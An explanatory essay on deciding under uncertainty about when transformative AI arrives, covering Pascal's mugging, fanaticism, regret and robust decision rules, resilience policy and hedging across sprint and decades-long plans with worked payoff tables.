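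This result depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior. On that prior, the chance that an action does more than 10 units of good is about 1 in 10^23, which practically rules out exceptional opportunities before anyone has looked for them. Large claims can survive a prior that falls more slowly, and Yudkowsky's original puzzle came from such a prior. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

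The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing claims of enormous influence. If one person decides the fate of N others, you should start by assuming a chance of about 1 in N that you are that person. This cancels out the N people in the payoff, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might apply even to claims probable enough to take seriously. The penalty is tolerable on the scale of the Earth. An astronomer who believes she alone has spotted an asteroid heading for 8 billion people must overcome odds of 8 billion to one. Good telescopes can supply evidence as strong as correctly predicting 33 coin tosses in a row, which would bring those odds to about even. A claim to affect 10^24 future lives needs evidence as strong as predicting 80 tosses. We have excellent evidence that we live before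 any settlement of space, but it fits a short human future as well as a long one. Nothing a person could observe would be strong enough to support a claim to affect 3^^^^3 lives, so someone who used the penalty could never find out that the mugger had the powers he claimed, even if he really had them.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less absurd than the alternatives. His example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund speculative research on computing in the very distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making an enormous number of blissful lives possible. He admits his own intuition favours preventing the death.

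But he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, because people often treat them as zero when they shouldn't. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These results are good evidence that people handle a 1% risk badly, but weaker evidence that their intuitions are wrong about a probability of 1 in 10^100, since intuitions can be wrong about small probabilities and right about far smaller ones.

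His main argument is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. Such a person thinks that, at some tiny probability, no prize is better than a guaranteed good of size v. They must then say whether any prize at that probability would be better than a smaller guaranteed good.

- If so, multiplying every payoff by the same number can change which option is better, even though the probabilities and proportions stay the same. A limit on value has this effect.
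- If not, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that the most trivial good at the higher one is at least as good as any prize at the lower one. A cutoff has this effect.

The definitions and two modest principles imply that one of these must happen. Wilkinson judges both to be worse than giving up a certain life for a 1 in 10^100 chance, but many philosophers disagree.

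Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found a flaw in the general form of the argument from distant galaxies and ancient Egypt, although that argument looks more decisive. That form relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell uses a St Petersburg game that produces N good lives (2, 4, 8 and so on), along with one further coin toss.

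| Option | Further coin lands heads | Further coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | N | N |
| X | 1 | 2N − 1 |
| Y | 2N − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2N | 2N |

W has a 1 in 2 chance of producing 2 lives, a 1 in 4 chance of 4, and so on. X and Y each have the same chances of producing 1 life, 3 lives, and so on, always one fewer than W. W is therefore better than either. Separability then implies that two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But if W produces N lives, both pairs produce 2N in total however the coins land, so one option would be better than another with an identical total.

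Three claims can't all be true: separability, the idea that only the number of lives matters, and the principle that W is better than a gamble with the same chances of fewer lives. So a fanatic who wants to keep the last two can't rely on separability in general. Russell also shows that a more limited version of separability can repair the argument for fanaticism. He says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that all the remaining consistent views are very strange.

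Beckstead and Thomas add that people may end up as fanatics without believing in fanaticism. Suppose you are 99% sure of a theory that limits value and give 1% to one that doesn't. If you handle doubt about moral theories as you handle other doubts, by maximising expected utility, and you never go against a choice that all your theories support, your own utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

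u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂

where both weights are positive. If u₂ has no upper limit, neither does u, however small its weight. The mugger only has to promise more. One way out is to act on whichever theory you find most probable and ignore the rest, but then a theory at 51% counts for everything and one at 49% for nothing.

### Asking less of a decision rule

Christian Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as the only requirement on our choices. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Nearly everyone accepts that we should choose a dominant option when there is one.

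On its own, this leaves most decisions open. In the funder's example, the slow project has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good and the quick one has a 95% chance of doing 5. The quick project is more likely to do at least 5 units, and the slow one is more likely to do at least 100, so neither dominates. Tarsney points out that the value of the world also depends on things other than the projects. Those things are hugely uncertain, and including that uncertainty can make one option dominate.

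Suppose the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, with a scale of b units. For these two projects, the hardest levels to satisfy are the low ones. There, the slow project is at least as likely to reach each level when

0.05 × (1 − e^(−100/b)) ≥ 0.95 × (1 − e^(−5/b))

If b is 1,000, the left side is 0.00476 and the right side is 0.00474, so the slow project dominates and the funder must choose it. If b is 500, the left side is smaller and the funder may choose either.

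The same method gives tiny probabilities much less power. Against a certain gain of 1 unit, a chance p of a prize, however large, can dominate only if p is above 1 − e^(−1/b), which is about 1 in 1,000 when b is 1,000. Below that, nobody has to take the gamble. This is the most attractive of the proposals, in my view, because the cutoff depends on how uncertain the world is rather than on an arbitrary choice.

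But the rule allows Pascal to pay the mugger, though it doesn't require him to, so it won't stop anyone from acting fanatically. Another drawback is that what the funder must do again depends on matters unrelated to either project, since uncertainty about distant galaxies increases b.

Falling back on expected value may not be possible either. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, examines the combination of three popular claims: that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all lives, and that we should maximise expected value. He argues that our uncertainty about the future may resemble the Pasadena game, in which a run of coin tosses leads to alternating gains and losses that keep growing. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

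1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. Repeatedly taking one gain and then two losses gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. No order is the correct one, so the game has no expected value. An option with any chance of leading to such a game, however small, also has no expected value. If every real option has some chance of this, these claims imply that no choice is ever better than another.

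Wilkinson concedes we might know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, but he thinks he has a stronger argument that the future's expected value is undefined. He also finds that several existing extensions of expected value theory fail to solve the problem, and describes a stronger one that might. The Pasadena game provably has no expected value, but the claim that the real future is like it depends on contestable judgements about evidence. A funder who counts only the good done before 2100 avoids the difficulty, because there is a limit to how much good is possible by then.

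### Odds of 5% and 10%

None of the cutoffs mentioned here is close to 5%, so fanatics and most of their opponents can agree that a 5% chance of AI arriving late deserves its full weight. But some of the proposals do affect the wager on long timelines, because they change the payoff rather than the probability.

A limit on value matters if humanity's whole future is at stake. Suppose saving humanity leads to 100 trillion lives if AI arrives early and 2,000 trillion if it arrives late. Without a limit, the late case has the higher expected value even if its probability is only 5%, because 0.05 × 20 is more than 0.95 × 1. With the formula N / (N + 1), where N is the number of lives in billions, both futures are worth almost exactly 1, and the early case wins by about 19 to 1. A limit this high makes practically no difference for projects that help a few thousand people.

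Shrinking the estimates matters more often. Suppose a planner guesses that a slow project would do 100 times as much good in the late case as a quick one would in the early case. From experience, the planner thinks such ratios centre on 1, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 10 either way. The guess has the same margin of error. Combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a median ratio of 10, which is below the 19 needed to favour the slow project if the late case has a 5% chance. But expected value uses the mean, which is about 38 because the ratio could still be in the hundreds, so the wager still favours the slow project. If experience instead puts two-thirds of the ratios within a factor of about 3, the mean falls to about 4 and the wager favours the quick project. The planner would need a record of how past projects turned out to know which prior to use.

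The argument that luck evens out over many bets is also weaker when the bets all depend on the same event. If a community backs 100 unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance of success, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds. If it backs 100 slow projects that all need AI to arrive late, and there is a 5% chance of that, there is at least a 95% chance that they all fail. The expected number of successes is at most five in both cases. Someone who trusts expected value only because it works over many bets therefore has little reason to make this wager.

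## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are not trusted

A 10% or 20% chance needs no special decision rule, but a planner may still need to know which is right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They consider the general shift towards earlier dates a robust signal and any specific date a weak one. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Even with the definition fixed, rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody can check the forecasters' record on AGI either, because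 it hasn't arrived.

### Three plans and three rules

Suppose a funder has to choose between a sprint that produces results within a few years, a decades-long plan that trains people and builds up research fields, and a mix of the two. The payoffs are invented. The last two columns give each plan's expected value, first with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for early, middle and late arrival, then with 45%, 35% and 20%.

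| Plan | AI arrives early | Middle | Late | Expected value at 50/40/10 | Expected value at 45/35/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Decades-long plan | 0 | 5 | 30 | 5.0 | 7.75 |
| Mixed plan | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 6.45 |

The sprint is the better plan at the first set of odds, but not at the second, where the decades-long plan is better. If the ratio of early to middle arrival stays the same, the better plan changes when the chance of a late arrival passes 15%. Brendan Halstead's correction for his own model's overconfidence, from a little over 10% to 20%, would be enough to change the funder's plan.

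Two older rules avoid the problem by not using probabilities. Under the first, the funder picks the plan whose worst result is best. The worst result is 1 for the sprint, 0 for the decades-long plan and 5 for the mixed plan, so the funder picks the mixed plan.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which is about models of the climate and the economy, argues that this rule is often too conservative. For example, the funder would have to choose a fourth plan worth 5.1 whatever happens over the mixed plan, even though the mixed plan is almost twice as good if AI arrives late and only 0.1 worse in its worst case. The rule also ignores how good the good outcomes are. If the decades-long plan's late payoff were 30 million instead of 30, the funder would still choose the mixed plan. This protects the funder from a Pascal's mugger who makes promises, but not from one who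 makes threats, because a bad enough outcome rules out a plan no matter how unlikely that outcome is.

The other rule uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given case than the best plan for that case. The funder finds each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policies. For the funder, the regrets are:

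| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret | Largest regret if a crash programme is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Decades-long plan | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Mixed plan | 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under this rule, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others, a well-known defect shown in the last column. The funder picks the decades-long plan from the original three. Suppose someone then proposes a crash programme worth 22 if AI arrives early and −20 otherwise. It has the worst result of the four plans, the largest regret (50) and the lowest expected value at both sets of odds, so the funder would not choose it under any of the three rules. But it raises the best early payoff from 10 to 22, which increases the decades-long plan's regret if AI arrives early, and the funder switches to the mixed plan.

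Whether this is a mistake depends on what regret means. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, acknowledges that the meaning of regret isn't obvious. One reading is that the largest regret is the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. The crash programme then matters if people could demand compensation for not getting it.

The regret rule has a worse problem when applied to the wager on long timelines. The decades-long plan wins as long as its late payoff is above 20, even if the chance of a late arrival is one in a billion, because the rule does not weight the payoff by its probability, as expected value does. The result also still depends on guesses about payoffs. If the late payoff were 19 instead of 30, the mixed plan would win.

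Policymakers often reason about regret without using the word. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should plan for early AI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, people may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will only have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

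The counterargument is that early rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hamper open-source developers and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so it is easy to treat this loss as zero. According to RAND's review, the argument for precaution can also justify almost any spending if taken to extremes, since people can always name some possible catastrophe.

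*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the regret rule to a narrower decision. An AI company divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers, and a regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works. Among the rules and technologies Gan tests, fixing the shares this early loses little unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

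Some choices barely depend on the disputed probability. In Gan's model, the regulator can take computing power from customers for safety research and use more of it early on. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% for someone who starts at 75%, and from 25% to 14% for someone who starts at 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of what the best rule tested achieves, so two people whose estimates of the danger differ threefold could agree on the plan. But customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month period in the model, and someone who thinks the danger is close to zero would not ask them to. A skeptic may also reject the risk judgements used to build the scenario behind these figures.

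### Plans that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision making is a more flexible approach. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed it at RAND from the early 1990s, after working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. They look for actions that should do a "reasonable job" compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that they use computer models to test plans rather than to improve predictions.

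An analyst runs a proposed plan through thousands of possible futures and looks for what the failures have in common. The analyst then changes the plan or chooses signals that would warn of those failures in time. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal, illustrates this with the board game Othello. If a player plans the whole game around the opponent's most likely moves, the first unexpected move makes the plan useless. The player could instead test simple strategies on billions of games. Suppose keeping as many moves open as possible works fairly well but tends to fail in the endgame. The player can start with that strategy, watch for the endgame and work out a response before it comes.

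For the funder, the simplest version is to set an acceptable payoff and count the cases in which each plan reaches it.

| Acceptable payoff | Sprint | Decades-long plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 20 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The mixed plan is the most robust if 5 or 6 is good enough. But a funder who thinks that anything below 20 means human extinction should choose the decades-long plan, because in their view a plan that reaches 5 every time still ends in extinction. The acceptable level is chosen before the analysis and can therefore determine its result.

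Being able to change course can help more than finding a better fixed plan. Suppose the funder starts with the sprint and turns to the decades-long work if AI hasn't arrived by the end of the early period. Starting late halves that work's payoff, so the results are 10, 4 and 15. The expected value is 8.1 at the first set of odds and 8.9 at the second. Both are higher than for any fixed plan, so the funder no longer has to decide whether the chance of a late arrival is 10% or 20%. But if the late payoff falls below about 9, the decades-long plan is again better at the second set of odds.

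In this example the signal is easy to read, because AI either has or hasn't arrived, but signs that it is about to arrive are harder to read. RAND's review suggests rethinking any plan that assumes long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it automates more than half of AI research. But it also warns against letting such signals trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

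Without a commitment made in advance, people can argue about what a signal means when it comes, as they did about METR's November report on Anthropic. Secrecy makes this worse because, according to the proposal with the Othello example, the signal may come too late for anyone to react if everyone keeps their progress secret for as long as possible.

### Who chooses the scenarios

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) applies the principles of robust decision making to governments. Its main example of what can go wrong is the UK's pandemic planning. Influenza topped the UK's list of pandemic threats and other risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. The UK's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than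 two years away or have an assessed likelihood below about 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit would exclude a transformative AI expected in 2035, however likely it was.

The team collected scenarios about loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a given government capability, such as the power to shut down a deployed AI system, would help. They then ranked the capabilities under five rules. One rule counted any capability that helps without doing serious harm, and another counted only those that are indispensable in the most severe scenarios.

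Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this result holds up, a government could begin preparing before it agrees on probabilities or on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32%. The pilot also suggests that preparing for the very worst cases could require few additional capabilities, since those needed only in such cases were all ways to contain AI systems or the computers they run on.

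These results are very preliminary. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, and each had at most two ratings. They also say that the choice of scenarios implicitly gives some risks more weight than others. Of the 15 planning scenarios on an American list, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting preparations towards it. To reduce this kind of bias, the researchers chose three yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and looked for a scenario for each combination of answers. But when more than one scenario fitted, they took the more severe one. Their collection also fits a fast AI takeoff better than slow development, so anyone planning for a late arrival should be careful with it.

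In the funder's table, the hidden weights can reverse the ranking of the plans without any new evidence about AI. When the three cases are weighted equally, the decades-long plan averages 11.7, the mixed plan 7 and the sprint 5. If an analyst divides early arrival into four scenarios, one for each year from 2027 to 2030, and leaves the other two cases alone, there are six scenarios. When those are weighted equally, the sprint averages 7.5, the mixed plan 6.5 and the decades-long plan 5.8.

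Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that experts should use several models and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. AI planning has mostly involved a narrower group. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on exercises in which participants advise a simulated American National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security and industry experts to discuss warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. Such people know a lot, but they may agree too easily about which futures are plausible.

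Scenarios can also mislead their users. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises policymakers for replacing probabilities with fictional scenarios and then treating them as predictions. Robust decision making partly guards against this, because a planner with thousands of scenarios is less likely to become attached to one. But the Othello example's author had not seen anyone use this kind of computer modelling in AI governance. Existing work uses a few dozen scenarios at most, or a single detailed story, as in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A single story can show that a policy is unworkable, but it can't show how the policy would do in other futures.

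### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that policymakers should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They say a useful probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

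Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further evidence might show that it was zero all along. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because more observation probably wouldn't tell us whether one will happen in the next decade.

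In their view, the other inputs to an expected value are no more reliable than the probabilities. Restricting access to AI might increase the danger instead of reducing it. People who count all future lives give extinction almost unlimited weight, while others don't. A liberal state should also avoid restricting freedom because of beliefs that people can reasonably reject, and nobody knows what value to assign to breaking that principle.

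Compromise won't solve this either, because some defences against one danger make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies or governments might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates power. Encouraging open models, which anyone can download and run, spreads power but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now to be better able to limit harm later. They divide the policies into four groups:

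- Protecting institutions such as the free press.
- Building knowledge and expertise, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical staff in government.
- Specific safeguards, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading power through competition, open models and multiple regulators.

They describe the first three as "no regret" policies that help whatever AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

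That last recommendation still involves a judgement about probability. Suppose open models do 1 unit of good if AI is a normal technology and 100 units of harm if it becomes a superintelligence. Encouraging them is then worthwhile only if the chance of superintelligence is below about 1%. Anyone who accepts payoffs like these and still recommends encouraging open models is acting as if the chance were that low. Readiness to change course would reduce the harm, but nobody can recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it. Governments also need a rough probability to decide how much to spend on the "no regret" policies.

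Forecasts about AI do have some grounding. In November, people could check the AI Futures Project's forecast of how much AI would speed up progress, and it was probably wrong. But a record of short-term forecasts is little help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case there.

Other critics say that calling AI "normal" misses the point. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (also posted elsewhere as *AI Is Not Normal Technology*), oliviahelens thinks people who call it normal may well be right about the job market in 2035, but that the question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The author also objects that AI could have gradual effects at first without being normal. Still, people who disagree about what AI is can agree on some policies. The author thinks the other side's policy advice, for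 example, may be correct anyway, because it is especially important not to slow down the defenders when a technology is so abnormal.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. According to the education writer Stephen Downes, who disagrees with it, the essay objects that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, restrict people who would not be responsible for those harms, and bypass the normal processes of government.

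The first objection is weak if the harm would be irreversible, because acting afterwards would be too late. RAND's review suggests a middle course. Security measures should respond to the abilities AI systems show in tests before release, without waiting for harm or for agreement about dates. Governments should build programmes to help workers in advance, but can wait for evidence of job losses before using them. This approach relies on evidence that people can check, and it lets each policy have its own timetable.

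Resilience also appeals to people who want their country to win the AI race. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country that develops advanced AI second could still come out ahead if AI accidents do it less damage. He tests this on four scenarios between radical abundance and human extinction, which all assume large benefits from AI but vary the damage. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out extinction, where a country's ability to recover would be useless.

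Another approach is to protect the government's ability to choose later, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls "optionality". Its essay *Radical Optionality* assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what such AI could do. The essay warns that uncertainty makes it tempting to delay, which has risks of its own. The "real possibility" is again a rough probability, but people with very different forecasts could accept it.

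### Hedging and portfolios

Toby Ord does use probabilities, but he agrees that nobody should rely on one date. In the Forethought essay, he warns government ministers against choosing whichever credible timeline they like best. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't carry on as usual just because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only blunt responses will be possible.

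Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival, when people will be least prepared, by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more. People who already specialise in AI risk may be hedging too much, and he wants more of them to take on slow projects.

If AI safety researchers convince the public that transformative AI will arrive by 2027 and it doesn't, they may have little influence left in 2035. Ord advises them to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI arrives later, and to be less willing to compromise their values to please the people who now run companies and governments. A sprint can therefore damage the slow work even when the two don't compete for money, and the funder's table leaves out this damage.

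A funder can hedge by splitting the money. Suppose half goes to the sprint and half to the decades-long plan, and each achieves half as much as it would with all the money. The results are 5, 4.5 and 15.5. The next table shows how much expected value the funder loses by not choosing the best of the original three plans.

| Choice | Loss at 50/40/10 | Loss at 45/35/20 |
|---|---|---|
| All on the sprint | 0 | 1.65 |
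| All on the decades-long plan | 1.7 | 0 |
| Half on each | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The split isn't the best choice at either set of odds, but it roughly halves the loss from trusting the wrong forecast. Putting about 26% of the money on the sprint and 74% on the decades-long plan also reduces the largest regret to 7.4, lower than for any of the three original plans. Splitting does better still if returns diminish, as in the logarithmic case earlier. But if a project needs a minimum amount of money to achieve anything, a half-funded sprint might achieve much less than half of what a fully funded one would.

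Delaney suggests that a whole community can also hedge by having its members specialise in different dates. Specialists can become good at their work, whereas someone who tries to prepare for every date may not become good at any of it. The community doesn't have to agree on the odds first, because people with different forecasts will tend to choose different projects. But Benson-Tilsen argues that people may neglect slow projects if left to themselves, so Ord wants funders and career advisers to look at the whole portfolio.

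This protection depends on people making different mistakes. The proposal with the Othello example would give many think tanks the same computer model to adapt, and its author acknowledges that they might then fail together. Organisations that start from the same model or the same widely read forecast can share its errors, so having several of them gives less protection than it seems to.

A portfolio also can't combine every policy. A government can pay for a fast-moving team to test new AI systems and also for doctoral students who will finish in 2032. But it can't get half the benefit of keeping powerful models secret by letting half the companies publish theirs, because anyone could copy even one published model.
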